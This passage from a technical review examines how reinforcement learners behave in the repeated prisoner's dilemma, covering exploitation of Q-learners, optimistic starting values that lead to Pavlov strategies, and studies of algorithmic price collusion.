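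*Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) argued that extortion works only on opponents that adapt to the incentives it creates, and that reinforcement learners would generally not be led into full cooperation. This holds for learners that judge actions round by round, but not always for learners that compare longer stretches of play.

Guaranteeing low regret when the opponent's reactions are counted also requires assumptions about the opponent. Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved that no learner that sees only its own payoffs can guarantee low policy regret if the opponent's memory is unlimited. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, suppose one possible opponent cooperates until the learner defects and then defects forever, while another cooperates forever if the learner's first move is defection and otherwise defects forever. Always cooperating earns 3 a round from the first, and always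 defecting earns 5 from the second. The learner doesn't know which opponent it faces when it makes its first move, and the wrong move leaves it with at most 1 a round after that. Whatever its probability of opening with cooperation, against one of the two it expects to earn at least 4/3 a round less than the better fixed choice would.

More forgiving opponents can cause the same problem. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) considers partners whose long-run response to a fixed action is the same whatever happened earlier. Such a partner can keep increasing how long the learner must repeat an action before it sees that response. In some games with three or more actions, every learning algorithm therefore has some partner of this type against which it does worse than the best fixed action would. The theorem does not cover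 games with two actions.

Liu and colleagues compare whole strategies instead of single actions and show that the players must also forget the distant past to some extent. Limiting each player to one round of memory is not enough, because players can pass on older information through their own moves, as they do in grim trigger.

Low policy regret doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues used a version of policy regret that counts only the opponent's reactions to recent moves. They proved that two no-regret learners also have low policy regret in this sense if a few recent moves barely change their behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such learners end up in mutual defection, and neither could have improved its payoff much by cooperating for a few rounds.

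### Controlling a Q-learner's estimates

A Q-learner without memory also estimates the value of single actions, but it is not necessarily a no-regret learner. In *Strategizing against Q-learners*, Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024) calculated how to exploit such a learner in the prisoner's dilemma. Their strategic player knows the payoffs and the learner's rule and sees every move.

1. The learner has one Q-value for each action, and both start at 0. It chooses by Boltzmann exploration with a temperature τ of 0.01. After each round, it moves the Q-value of the action it played 5% of the way toward the payoff it received.
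2. The strategist repeats these calculations, so it always knows both Q-values.
3. The two Q-values determine the learner's probability of cooperating. Together with the players' next moves, they also determine the next Q-values. The strategist can therefore treat them as the state of a system that it controls through its own moves.
4. It divides the range of each Q-value into 100 intervals. For every combination of intervals, it uses dynamic programming, which works backward from later payoffs, to find the move with the highest discounted value at γ = 0.8.

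Two of these Q-learners cooperated 95% of the time, averaged over 100 trials. When the strategist replaced one of them, the figure fell to 60%, because the strategist often defected while the learner kept cooperating. The strategist's utility was 0.2051, compared with 0.1041 for a Q-learner in its place.

The strategist's utility nearly doubled mainly because of its early play, since the first ten rounds carry 89% of the total weight at γ = 0.8. The fall in cooperation, which Arslantas and colleagues tracked throughout the game, is better evidence of continued exploitation than the rise in utility. They also proved a limit on the error from dividing the Q-values into intervals. With their settings, that limit is larger than any total payoff the game allows, so the evidence that the method works comes from the simulations.

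The method relies on the outdated estimate that a Q-learner keeps for whichever action it is not playing. Suppose the payoffs are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 (the conventional ones divided by ten), and the learner values cooperating at 0.15 and defecting at 0.1. With τ = 0.01, the learner defects in only about one round in 150. If the strategist alternates between cooperating and defecting, the learner earns an average of 0.15 by cooperating, so its Q-value for cooperating stays near that level. The strategist averages 0.4, more than the 0.3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

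The learner would average 0.3 by defecting against this strategist. But its estimate for defection is still 0.1, from when both players were defecting, and it rarely tries defection again. If it defects in a round when the strategist cooperates, the estimate rises only to 0.12.

Several such accidents could still make defection look better. If the learner then starts defecting regularly, the strategist can defect too until the learner's Q-value for defecting has fallen back toward 0.1. Meanwhile, the learner's Q-value for cooperating stays near 0.15, so it soon returns to cooperation. The outdated estimates therefore keep the learner cooperating while it is being exploited and bring it back to cooperation after it has started defecting.

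A learner could avoid this by updating both Q-values after every round, but it would need the payoff that the other action would have earned. Its Q-value for defecting would then end up at least 0.1 higher, and it would almost always defect. No-regret rules such as EXP3 work without this extra information by giving more weight to payoffs from actions they rarely play. They also end up defecting, so fixing the outdated estimates also removes the cooperation that two Q-learners had achieved.

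Arslantas and colleagues conclude from this that a firm that uses a Q-learner to set prices, hoping it will tacitly collude with a rival's, risks exploitation by a more sophisticated rival. But the same control method can benefit the learners when interests coincide. In a three-player game with shared payoffs, replacing one Q-learner with a strategist raised everyone's average payoff from 0.1593 to 0.2396.

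### Computing power, noise and incomplete knowledge

Planning against a learner with two Q-values is a small problem. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* proves that planning can be much harder in games that are not zero-sum. Unless P = NP, which is widely doubted, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a total payoff close to that of the best sequence of moves against a mean-based learner. The shortfall per round does not shrink as the game gets longer, and randomising does not help.

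Ahmadi and colleagues prove a similar result for a learner that always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. Even in zero-sum games, it is NP-hard to find a sequence of actions against this learner whose total payoff is within any constant factor of the best possible. Zero-sum games are easy against no-regret learners, because an optimiser that plays its best reply in every round comes within the learner's regret of the highest possible total. The two results are compatible because this learner's rule is not a no-regret rule.

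Neither hardness result protects a learner in the prisoner's dilemma, since both rely on games with many actions. With two actions per player and n rounds, Ahmadi and colleagues' exact method takes on the order of 8n² steps if the learner's behaviour depends only on how often the optimiser has played each action. For 1,000 rounds, this is about 8 million steps, which an ordinary computer can do quickly.

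Random errors in the learner's calculations do not reliably protect it either, at least in zero-sum games. There, a no-regret learner limits the optimiser's total gain above the value of the game to the learner's own regret. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, studied a family of rules that includes multiplicative weights, without noise. They found two ways to gain:

- **Playing a fixed safe mix** earns extra while the learner is still working out which actions are bad. The gain grows as the learner's step size shrinks.
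- **Alternating between strategies** earns extra from the learner's delayed adjustments. The gain grows with the step size and the length of the game.

At the step size that best limits the total gain, the gain grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Over a million rounds, the total gain is on the order of 1,000, or 0.001 per round.

*Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026), by the same researchers, adds noise to the learner's totals and lets its step size shrink during the game. It proves that a fixed mix then gains at most a constant amount, however long the game lasts. The gain from alternating can still grow like the square root of the number of rounds, under certain conditions on the noise and the learner's responsiveness. These results do not apply to the prisoner's dilemma, which is not zero-sum. But the count of cooperative rounds above holds for any learner in the prisoner's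 dilemma whose average regret goes to zero, with or without noise.

In *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, Handina, Li and colleagues (2026) study an optimiser that does not know the learner's payoffs. Against some no-regret rules, the number of rounds needed to find a mixed strategy that earns close to the Stackelberg value can grow exponentially with the number of actions. In a large class of games, an accurate simulator of the learner reduces this growth to polynomial.

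An optimiser that has only a prediction of the learner's payoffs cannot, in general, guarantee itself both a near-Stackelberg payoff when the prediction is accurate and low regret when it is inaccurate.

Ahmadi and colleagues consider an optimiser that knows only a list of rules the learner might use. If each rule looks back a fixed number of rounds, their algorithm earns at least half of the best possible total, minus an amount that becomes negligible per round in a long game. The algorithm requires a neutral action that gives both players zero and clears the learner's memory. The prisoner's dilemma has no such action.

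How much an exploiter needs to know depends on its method. It can defect every round without knowing anything about the learner. To extort, it needs to know the payoffs and face an opponent that responds to long-run results. Arslantas and colleagues' method requires the most knowledge, including the learner's starting values, learning rate and temperature. They present it as a benchmark for strategists that know less.

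### What each defence costs

The table compares three defences using long-run averages under the conventional payoffs, with the defender's average first. The third defence, (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4), is one of the strategies that Chen and Fu call unbending.

| Defence | Against always defect | Against tit-for-tat | Against extortion with χ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ordinary regret | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
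| Low policy regret | 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 | 1.91 and 3.73 |
| Unbending strategy | 0.78 and 1.89 | 3 and 3 | 1.40 and 2.20 |

A learner with low ordinary regret protects its minimum payoff but gives up cooperation, even with a partner that would reciprocate. Judged only by its own payoff, a learner with low policy regret does at least as well against all three opponents, although the extortioner takes most of the benefit.

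The unbending strategy protects the terms of cooperation but does not guarantee a minimum payoff of P, since it earns less than that against a permanent defector. Against an extortioner, it does better than giving in only if the extortioner adapts. If the extortioner switches to fair play partway through a long match, the defender averages 1.40 before the switch and 3 afterwards. Its overall average exceeds the 1.91 from giving in if the switch comes within about the first 68% of the match.

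## 2023 to 2025: Optimistic starting values lead Q-learners to Pavlov

A Q-learner that remembers the last round may settle on a cooperative strategy or on always defect. In 2023, Bertrand and colleagues posted a proof that suitable starting Q-values take a learner from always defect to Pavlov when it plays against a copy of itself. They presented the proof at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025.

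### Strategies that reproduce themselves

A strategy reproduces itself if it is a best reply to itself, because a learner facing it then learns to play it too. Usui and Ueda found that only always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov reproduce themselves over a range of discount factors. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds the same three for learners that rarely explore, in the simplified game with a benefit b and a cost c.

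Bertrand and colleagues set all four payoffs with one number g between 1 and 2: T = 2 + g, R = 2g, P = 2 and S = g. Most of their experiments use g = 1.8 and γ = 0.6, so T, R, P and S are 3.8, 3.6, 2 and 1.8. Cooperating then lowers a player's own payoff by 0.2 and raises the other player's by 1.8. Pavlov reproduces itself here at any γ above 0.125, whereas with the conventional payoffs no γ below 1 is high enough. Most of the experiments therefore use a game that strongly favours cooperation.

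The table gives the correct Q-values when both players use the same strategy and never explore. The value of cooperating comes first in each pair.

| Strategy | after CC | after CD or DC | after DD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 4.8 and 5 | 4.8 and 5 | 4.8 and 5 |
| Grim trigger | 9 and 6.8 | 4.8 and 5 | 4.8 and 5 |
| Pavlov | 9 and 8.24 | 6.24 and 7.4 | 9 and 8.24 |

In every cell, the move that the strategy prescribes has the higher value, so a learner with these values has no reason to change.

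Tit-for-tat fails this test because a player whose partner has just defected alone does better by abandoning the rule. With the payoffs above and a partner who keeps playing tit-for-tat, the player gets 9 by cooperating from then on, but only about 7.6 by retaliating as the rule prescribes.

Lose-shift, which cooperates only after mutual defection, fails for a different reason. Two lose-shift players cooperate after DD and defect in the following round. If one player defects alone after DD, that player gets T instead of R, and both still defect in the following round. Deviating therefore raises the immediate payoff without changing later play, so lose-shift is not a best reply to itself. A learner can adopt lose-shift temporarily but should not keep it if it tries the alternatives.

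Lack of experience can also leave a learner with a strategy that is not a best reply. Usui and Ueda had a Q-learner play against a fixed grim trigger player, with payoffs of 6, 4, 1 and 0 and γ = 0.2. The best reply was to always defect, but the learner ended up with grim trigger. Its first defection ended cooperation for good, so it could correct its value for defecting after mutual cooperation only once. When the opponent made a mistake in 1% of rounds, cooperation sometimes resumed, and the learner found that defecting was better.

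### What optimism does for a single learner

Optimistic starting values are an older method for making a learner explore. In *Convergence of Optimistic and Incremental Q-Learning*, Even-Dar and Mansour analysed a learner that always plays the action with the highest Q-value instead of exploring at random. If all its Q-values start high enough, each action it tries returns less than predicted, so that action's Q-value falls and the learner switches to one it has tried less. They proved that, with high probability, such a learner comes close to the best possible policy in a fixed environment.

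The starting values are very high. Each update at a learning rate of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old value, so only about 35% of the starting value remains after ten updates. A Q-value therefore has to start at about 2.9 times the highest total payoff the environment allows if it is to stay above that total through ten updates, whatever payoffs the learner receives. The theorem sets a minimum for the starting values but no maximum.

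In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the other player learns too, so this theorem does not apply directly. Bertrand and colleagues borrow the idea but use lower starting values. Their learner needs to be optimistic only about the alternatives to its current action.

### The theorem without exploration

Both players in the theorem use one shared Q-table, each reading the last round from its own side. In every round the algorithm corrects one entry, using player 1's state, move and payoff. Player 2's experience does not change the table. The learner starts after a round of mutual defection, with a table in which defecting has the higher value in every state, and it never explores. Bertrand and colleagues require the starting values to satisfy

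P/(1 − γ) < Q(DD, C) < (P + γR)/(1 − γ²) < Q(CC, C) < R/(1 − γ)

and Q(DD, D) < Q(CC, C). The term on the left is the value of permanent mutual defection, and the one on the right is the value of permanent mutual cooperation. The middle term is the value of alternating between the two, starting with a round of mutual defection. With the payoffs above and γ = 0.6, the three come to 5, 6.5 and 9, so Q(DD, C) must lie between 5 and 6.5 and Q(CC, C) between 6.5 and 9.

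Suppose α = 0.1, as in the experiments, and the table starts with Q(DD, D) = 6.4, Q(DD, C) = 6, Q(CC, D) = 7.5 and Q(CC, C) = 7.

1. **Always defect.** Both players defect, and the learner corrects only Q(DD, D). Each payoff of 2 moves that value toward 5, and the distance from 5 shrinks by 4% a round. After nine updates it has fallen to 5.97, below the 6 for cooperating.
2. **Lose-shift.** Both players now cooperate after DD, but they still defect after CC, so they alternate. Q(DD, C) rises because cooperating earns 3.6. Q(CC, D) falls because it started above what alternating can earn. After four alternations it is 6.94, below the 7 for cooperating.
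3. **Pavlov.** The players cooperate after DD and then keep cooperating after CC. The only value that still changes is Q(CC, C), which rises toward 9.

| Rounds played | Q(DD, D) | Q(DD, C) | Q(CC, D) | Q(CC, C) | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.40 | 6.00 | 7.50 | 7.00 | Always defect |
| 9 | 5.97 | 6.00 | 7.50 | 7.00 | Lose-shift |
| 11 | 5.97 | 6.21 | 7.32 | 7.00 | Lose-shift |
| 13 | 5.97 | 6.39 | 7.17 | 7.00 | Lose-shift |
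| 15 | 5.97 | 6.54 | 7.05 | 7.00 | Lose-shift |
| 17 | 5.97 | 6.67 | 6.94 | 7.00 | Pavlov |
| 118 | 5.97 | 6.78 | 6.94 | 8.97 | Pavlov |

The learner never encounters a one-sided defection, so its values for CD and DC stay where they started. In both states, defection started with the higher value, which matches Pavlov. The learner would therefore defect after a one-sided round because of its starting values. It has not yet learned that defecting there is a good move.

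The time to each switch is roughly proportional to 1/α. With α = 0.01, the first switch takes 84 updates instead of 9.

### Starting values that are too low or too high

If Q(DD, C) starts at 4.5 and the rest of the table stays the same, the learner never leaves mutual defection, and each player earns 2 a round. Q(DD, D) falls toward 5 but never below it, so defecting always has the higher Q-value.

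If Q(CC, C) starts at 6, the learner reaches lose-shift and stays there, because Q(CC, D) falls toward 6.5, the value of alternating, and never reaches 6. The players cooperate every other round and average 2.8, compared with 3.6 for steady cooperation.

Bertrand and colleagues give both lower and upper limits for how optimistic the starting values can be, and report that the learner does not reach Pavlov if any of their conditions fails. This is correct for the lower limits, but following the updates by hand gives a different result for the upper ones.

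Suppose Q(DD, C) starts at 8, well above its upper limit of 6.5, with Q(DD, D) = 8.3, Q(CC, D) = 9 and Q(CC, C) = 8.5. The learner still reaches lose-shift after three rounds and Pavlov after three alternations. The proof doesn't use the upper limit on Q(DD, C) in the step from lose-shift to Pavlov. That step requires the learner to keep preferring cooperation after DD while the players alternate, and a higher starting value doesn't prevent this.

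Now suppose Q(CC, C) starts at 9.5, above its limit of 9, with Q(CC, D) = 10 and the original values of 6.4 and 6 after DD. The learner reaches lose-shift after nine rounds and Pavlov after two alternations. But steady cooperation is worth only 9, so Q(CC, C) falls. After 20 rounds of cooperating from CC, it drops below Q(CC, D), which is then 9.22, and both players defect once. That defection lowers Q(CC, D) to 8.92. Q(CC, C) never falls below 9, so the players return to cooperation and stay there. In this case, starting within the upper limit would prevent one relapse but leave the final outcome the same.

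Without exploration, only the lower limits seem essential, which agrees with Even-Dar and Mansour's result for a single learner. This matters in practice because Bertrand and colleagues suggest finding suitable starting values by first letting the learner play with ε = 1/2, so that both players move at random. Such a learner comes to value defecting at 7.25 and cooperating at 7.05 in every state. These values break two of the stated conditions, because Q(DD, C) is above 6.5 and Q(DD, D) is above Q(CC, C), but the learner still reaches Pavlov after three rounds of defection and three alternations.

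Random play produces optimistic starting values because a random partner cooperates half the time. Once both players use the resulting Q-table, both defect and earn much less than its values predict.

A table of zeros, a common default, is too pessimistic here because permanent defection is worth 5. Subtracting 3.8 from every payoff makes the same table optimistic, since every payoff is then zero or less. The two games are strategically identical, so whether a learner starts out optimistic depends on the scale the programmer chose for the payoffs.

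### What the shared table removes

Without exploration, two players who share one Q-table always make the same move as each other after CC or DD. Neither ever defects against a cooperator, so the payoffs T and S don't affect the path to Pavlov. The learner in effect chooses only between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so it doesn't face a dilemma.

With the conventional payoffs and γ = 0.9, for example, the three limits become 10, about 19.5 and 30, and a learner that starts within them goes through the same three phases. Pavlov is not an equilibrium in that game, but a learner that never explores cannot discover this. Bertrand and colleagues exclude such games by assuming that γ is high enough for Pavlov to reproduce itself, but the path without exploration does not depend on that assumption.

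Sharing a Q-table also means that both players start to cooperate in the same round, so the first attempt succeeds. In the first worked example of Q-learning, a player that explored cooperation after mutual defection usually met a defector, which brought the value of cooperating back down.

Two separate learners with identical tables would also keep choosing the same actions if neither explored, but a small difference between the tables can break this. Suppose player 1 starts with the table above, player 2 starts with Q(DD, C) = 5.9 instead of 6, and both assign a value of 6 to defecting after a one-sided round. After nine rounds, player 1 cooperates while player 2 defects.

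- Player 1 gets 1.8, and its value for cooperating after DD falls from 6 to 5.94. That is below its 5.97 for defecting, so it goes back to defection.
- Player 2 gets 3.8, and its value for defecting after DD rises from 5.97 to 6.11. It is now further from cooperating than before.

The theorem's argument no longer applies to separate learners, but this does not prove that they fail. Bertrand and colleagues call the shared table the major limitation of their analysis. They cite simulations in Barfuss and Meylahn's *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (2023) as evidence that separate learners still cooperate most of the time.

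The theorem also covers only learners whose starting table prescribes defection in every state and has values within the limits. It therefore shows that Q-learners can leave mutual defection, but not how often learners with arbitrary starting values would.

### Adding exploration

Exploration brings one-sided defection back into the game. Each player now departs from its greedy action with probability ε, and Bertrand and colleagues prove a weaker result. They keep the same starting conditions and assume that ε is small enough for Pavlov to reproduce itself. For any δ above zero, the learner then reaches a cooperative strategy with probability at least 1 − δ, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α, provided that

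α ≤ C log(1/ε) / log(1/δ)

for some constant C. A rarely exploring learner can therefore use a higher learning rate.

The theorem counts both Pavlov and lose-shift as cooperative, which weakens it considerably because two lose-shift players cooperate only half the time. Bertrand and colleagues summarise the result as convergence to Pavlov, but the theorem as stated does not guarantee that. Their proof allows the learner to return from lose-shift to always defect and then try again.

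The proof treats exploration as a disturbance of the path described above.

1. It bounds the probability that exploratory moves happen in more than k rounds.
2. It bounds how far one update can move a Q-value. The limit is α(T − S)/(1 − γ), which is 0.5 in the experiments.
3. It shows that if k is small enough, the exploratory moves cannot change the order of the Q-values, so the greedy moves still bring about the switch.

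These bounds are very cautious. In the worked example, Q(DD, C) starts 1 above the value of permanent defection, and the proof requires 4k × 0.5 to be less than this gap. So k must be zero, and the argument covers only runs with no exploration in the first nine rounds. With ε = 0.01, such runs happen about 83% of the time. The proof's formula for this probability, 1 − 2⁹ × 2ε, is negative at that ε, so it gives no guarantee.

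The constant C has a similar problem. Bertrand and colleagues state that it does not depend on γ, the payoffs or the starting values, but the limit on k in their proof involves all three. The theorem establishes that small enough rates work, but only the experiments can show which rates are small enough in practice.

### Experiments with different rates

Bertrand and colleagues ran simulations with α = 0.1 and averaged the Q-values over 100 runs. With ε = 0.01, the averages followed nearly the same path as without exploration. They then varied α and ε, running each combination 100 times for 2,000 rounds. Cooperation was more frequent when α and ε were lower, as the theorem predicts, and no run reached cooperation at ε = 0.2.

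Bertrand and colleagues explain this failure by saying that Pavlov no longer reproduces itself when ε is that large. Their own equations do not support this. With the payoffs and γ of the experiment, cooperating after CC is worth more than defecting by

0.6(1 − 2ε)(1.6 − 3.6ε) − 0.2

This margin is 0.76 without exploration and stays positive until ε reaches about 0.255. At ε = 0.2 it is still about 0.12.

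More likely, the path to Pavlov becomes unreliable well before Pavlov stops being an equilibrium. A margin of 0.12 is small compared with the random changes in Q-values that frequent exploration causes. Leaving always defect is also harder, because a partner who cooperates by accident in a fifth of rounds raises the value of permanent defection from 5 to 5.9. A starting value for Q(DD, C) of 5.5, which satisfies the theorem's conditions, would then be too low.

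Exploration can also lower the optimistic values. If a player cooperates by accident after DD while the other defects, it gets 1.8, and its value for cooperating after DD usually falls. The learner has to make the first switch before too many of these accidents. Lowering α does not help much on average, because the learner then takes more rounds to switch and has more accidents before it does. But each accident has a smaller effect, so the result depends less on luck.

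In another experiment, without exploration, Bertrand and colleagues raised g from 1.75 to 1.9 and found that both switches came sooner. The first phase involves only the payoff P, which is 2 for any g, so the earlier first switch probably reflects different starting values. Starting values from random play would have this effect, because the value of defecting would exceed that of cooperating by 2 − g. Raising g shrinks this gap, so it takes less time to close.

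The effect of starting values depends on how much a learner explores early on. Komatsu (2026), in *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game*, tested this in a game where cooperating always gives the higher payoff, with T = 2, R = 3, P = 0 and S = 1. The two learners had separate Q-tables with the same starting values, and their exploration rate declined over time. Each row of the table covers 1,000 trials, excluding those in which the learners ended with different strategies.

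| Starting values | Initial exploration rate | Always cooperate | Pavlov | Lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Favour Pavlov | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Favour lose-shift | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| All zero | 0.02 | 823 | 64 | 13 |
| Favour Pavlov | 0.02 | 1 | 999 | 0 |
| Favour lose-shift | 0.02 | 0 | 7 | 993 |

Learners that began by moving at random all learned the best reply to a random player, whatever their starting values. Those that explored little nearly always kept the strategy that their starting values favoured. Lose-shift can last in this game because R is higher than T, so a player gains nothing by defecting alone after mutual defection.

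Komatsu's game is not a prisoner's dilemma, and its starting values favour a strategy directly, whereas the theorem's starting values favour defection and then lead learners away from it. But the experiment supports caution about Q-learning results, which may mostly reflect the starting values if a study begins with little exploration. Heavy early exploration largely erases the effect of those values.

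### Deep Q-networks

Bertrand and colleagues also tested deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the Q-values. A programmer cannot simply write the desired starting values into a network, so they used random play to produce them. The experiment had two stages:

1. A small network with 32 hidden units learned against a random player for 500 iterations, according to the text of the paper, or 600, according to its list of settings. This taught it to always defect, with optimistic values.
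2. The network then played against itself for up to 10,000 iterations, with γ = 0.8. Its exploration rate fell from 0.5 to 0.01. Each iteration used a batch of 16,384 moves.

The network reached Pavlov after about 6,000 iterations. The plot shows five runs and their average.

The result suggests that the outcome does not depend on a lookup table, but the network reached Pavlov by a different path from the one in the proof. It first learned to cooperate after CD, when it had just been exploited, then after DD and then after CC. It went back to defecting after CD only at the end, whereas the learner in the theorem defects after CD throughout. Updating a network changes its estimates for several states at once, which may explain the difference. The experiment therefore supports the claim that self-play can lead from defection to Pavlov more strongly than it supports the theorem's account of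 how.

It also does not show how much the optimistic start contributed. The network began self-play with an exploration rate of one half, which may have changed its values considerably. Bertrand and colleagues report no comparison with networks that started without the random opponent.

### The trained table against a permanent defector

In self-play, the learner faces only a copy of itself, so it never meets an opponent that behaves differently. Suppose that after a long run of cooperation, a player who always defects replaces the copy.

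If learning is off, the table plays fixed Pavlov. Against a defector, it cooperates after DD and gets 1.8, then defects after CD and gets 2. It averages 1.9 a round, only 0.1 less than it would get by always defecting. The defector averages 2.9, which is more than the 2 it would get from another defector but less than the 3.6 from mutual cooperation. Pavlov loses less here than with the conventional payoffs because cooperating with a defector lowers its payoff by only 0.2.

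If learning is on, the table adapts even without exploration. Take the final values from the worked example, and suppose that Q(CD, D) is 6 and Q(CD, C) is too low to matter.

1. In the first round, the learner cooperates after CC and gets 1.8. Q(CC, C) falls from about 9 to 8.64.
2. The learner then alternates between defecting after CD and cooperating after DD. Each time it cooperates after DD, that move's value falls, from 6.78 at the start to 5.91 after nine attempts.
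3. This is below the 5.97 for defecting, so in round 21 the learner defects after DD for the first time. Both values are still above what they earn, and it switches between the two moves as each disappoints it. Over the next 65 rounds, it cooperates about a quarter of the time.
4. Eventually the value of cooperating after DD falls below 5. The value of defecting never does, so from then on the learner always defects.

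The learner thus protects itself, but it has lost the optimism that led it to cooperate, and its Q(DD, C) is now below the theorem's lower limit. If it played a copy of itself again, starting from mutual defection and without exploring, both would defect forever.

The learner's strategy is now grim trigger rather than always defect. The learner experienced only one bad round after CC, so its value for cooperating there is still 8.64, against 6.94 for defecting.

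This matters if the next opponent is a fixed Pavlov player. Starting from mutual defection, the learner defects in every round while Pavlov cooperates in every second one. The learner, previously exploited by a defector, now exploits Pavlov, averaging 2.9 to Pavlov's 1.9, although it would earn 3.6 by cooperating. A single exploratory cooperation after DD can change this, because Pavlov also cooperates then and the players reach CC, where both of their strategies prescribe cooperation.

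## 2020 to 2026: Whether Q-learners trained separately cooperate

The two players in Bertrand and colleagues' theorem share one Q-table, so without exploration they start cooperating in the same round. Competing firms that set prices by algorithm have separate tables, and economists wanted to know whether their algorithms could still learn to keep prices high. Price competition resembles a prisoner's dilemma with more than two moves, because each firm gains by undercutting the other but both earn less if both do it.

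Cooperation between firms harms their customers. In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) define collusion as play that earns the players more than the one-round equilibrium and leaves a third party worse off. Their example is RealPage, which the US Department of Justice sued in August 2024, alleging that its pricing software had helped landlords coordinate rent increases on millions of apartments. Antitrust policy typically targets explicit agreements, and algorithms that learn to keep prices high without communicating make no such agreement.

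### Algorithms that punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two separate Q-learners compete in a simulated market:

1. Each firm chooses one of 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the one-round equilibrium price to slightly above the price a monopolist would charge.
2. The state is the last pair of prices. This gives 225 states and 3,375 Q-values per learner.
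3. The learning rate α is 0.15 and the discount factor γ is 0.95. Each Q-value starts at what that price would earn against a rival that sets prices at random.
4. The learners explore less and less. They choose at random in 67% of rounds after 100,000 rounds and in 2% after a million.
5. A session ends when neither learner's strategy has changed for 100,000 rounds.

Across 1,000 sessions, the firms gained on average 85% of the difference between equilibrium profit and monopoly profit. Other learning and exploration rates gave gains of 70% to 90%. The gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

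To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained learner to cut its price for one round. The rival cut its price in response, and both usually returned to the old prices within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the profits of the learner that made it in more than 95% of cases. The profit gain fell to 16% when γ was 0.35, as one would expect if the threat of later punishment sustains high prices.

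The response resembles how Pavlov recovers from a one-sided defection. Grim trigger never appeared, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to its inability to recover from accidental price cuts.

In about half of the sessions, each learner's strategy was a best reply to the other's along the path they followed. On average, a learner gave up only 0.2% of its payoff by not playing its best reply. Calvano and colleagues concluded that even a very smart opponent could gain little by exploiting the trained algorithms. They left open whether an opponent could exploit the algorithms during training. Arslantas and colleagues later showed that a Q-learner without memory can be exploited while it is learning.

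### Whether punishment explains the high prices

Learners can also reach high prices because they stop exploring alternatives. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated algorithms that bought and sold a storable good, with batteries as the application. The algorithms soon behaved as if they were colluding, and Abada and Lambin argued that imperfect exploration could be the cause. Meylahn and Schäfer take this argument to mean that when exploration fades away, the apparent punishments may be a by-product of learning.

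An example from the prisoner's dilemma shows how this could happen. Suppose two learners have no memory, care only about immediate payoffs, and play with payoffs of 3.8, 3.6, 2 and 1.8 and a learning rate of α = 0.1. They first move at random for a long time, so each values cooperating at about 2.7 and defecting at about 2.9. Exploration then stops. Both defect and earn 2, and after three rounds the value of defecting has fallen to 2.66, so both switch to cooperation, earn 3.6 and never defect again. Either could earn 3.8 by defecting alone, but neither tries it, and neither could punish the other for doing so.

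Abada's *Collusion by mistake* also uses a basic social dilemma to show that imperfect exploration can lead to seeming collusion. Lambin's *Less than meets the eye* (2024) applies the argument to Calvano and colleagues' market. The learners form their first estimates while their rivals are also experimenting, and these estimates remain wrong after both stop experimenting. Lambin argues that this produces both the high prices and the apparent punishments, and that the punishments do not cause the high prices.

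In *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied to a related finding by John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes, whose simulated algorithms kept prices high even when they had no memory or maximized only current profits. Punishment therefore could not explain the high prices. Calvano and colleagues call this spurious collusion and attribute it to optimistic starting values. They compared such values with random exploration that starts out frequent and becomes rarer, in a market where the unit cost was 1 and the monopoly price was 2.

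Learners without memory that explored at random almost always settled on the lowest available price above cost, about 1.07. Those with optimistic starting values kept prices well above cost. With one round of memory, learners that explored at random reached high prices only when the discount factor γ was high enough, in which case they also punished forced price cuts. Those with optimistic starting values reached high prices even with γ near zero, and did not punish forced price cuts.

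By this standard, a Q-learner can also reach Pavlov spuriously. With the conventional payoffs, optimistic learners that never explore can reach it even though it is not an equilibrium.

The reply leaves a factual disagreement. Lambin reports that learners without memory also reach high prices in the 2020 market, but Calvano and colleagues had found that such learners made only modest profit gains there, little more than the coarse price grid could cause by itself. How quickly exploration fades may matter. Calvano and colleagues attribute the high prices in Waltman and Kaymak's earlier model of competing firms to exploration that faded too fast.

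A large replication casts more doubt on the punishment explanation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs in almost the same market, then turned learning off and tested their strategies. A forced price cut again led to a price drop by the rival, and 98% of pairs returned to their earlier prices. Three further results are harder to reconcile with a learned threat:

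- **Price increases.** When one firm raised its price to the monopoly level, its rival cut its own price in 960 pairs.
- **New partners.** Average prices were 67% of the way from the equilibrium price to the monopoly price. After Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired learners from different training runs, the figure fell to 13%.
- **Better deviations.** A single price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But the best possible reply to the partner's fixed strategy raised a firm's profits by 17.5% on average.

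The response to price increases is weak evidence by itself, because Pavlov also defects after any round in which the players made different moves, and it can still be an equilibrium. The third result matters more, because a threat that makes only one kind of deviation unprofitable does not deter a player who can plan a better one. This result also means that a well-informed opponent could exploit these trained learners, contrary to the 2020 conclusion. Part of the difference may come from the training, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained most pairs for a fixed 2 million rounds with regular restarts, instead of waiting for the strategies to stop changing.

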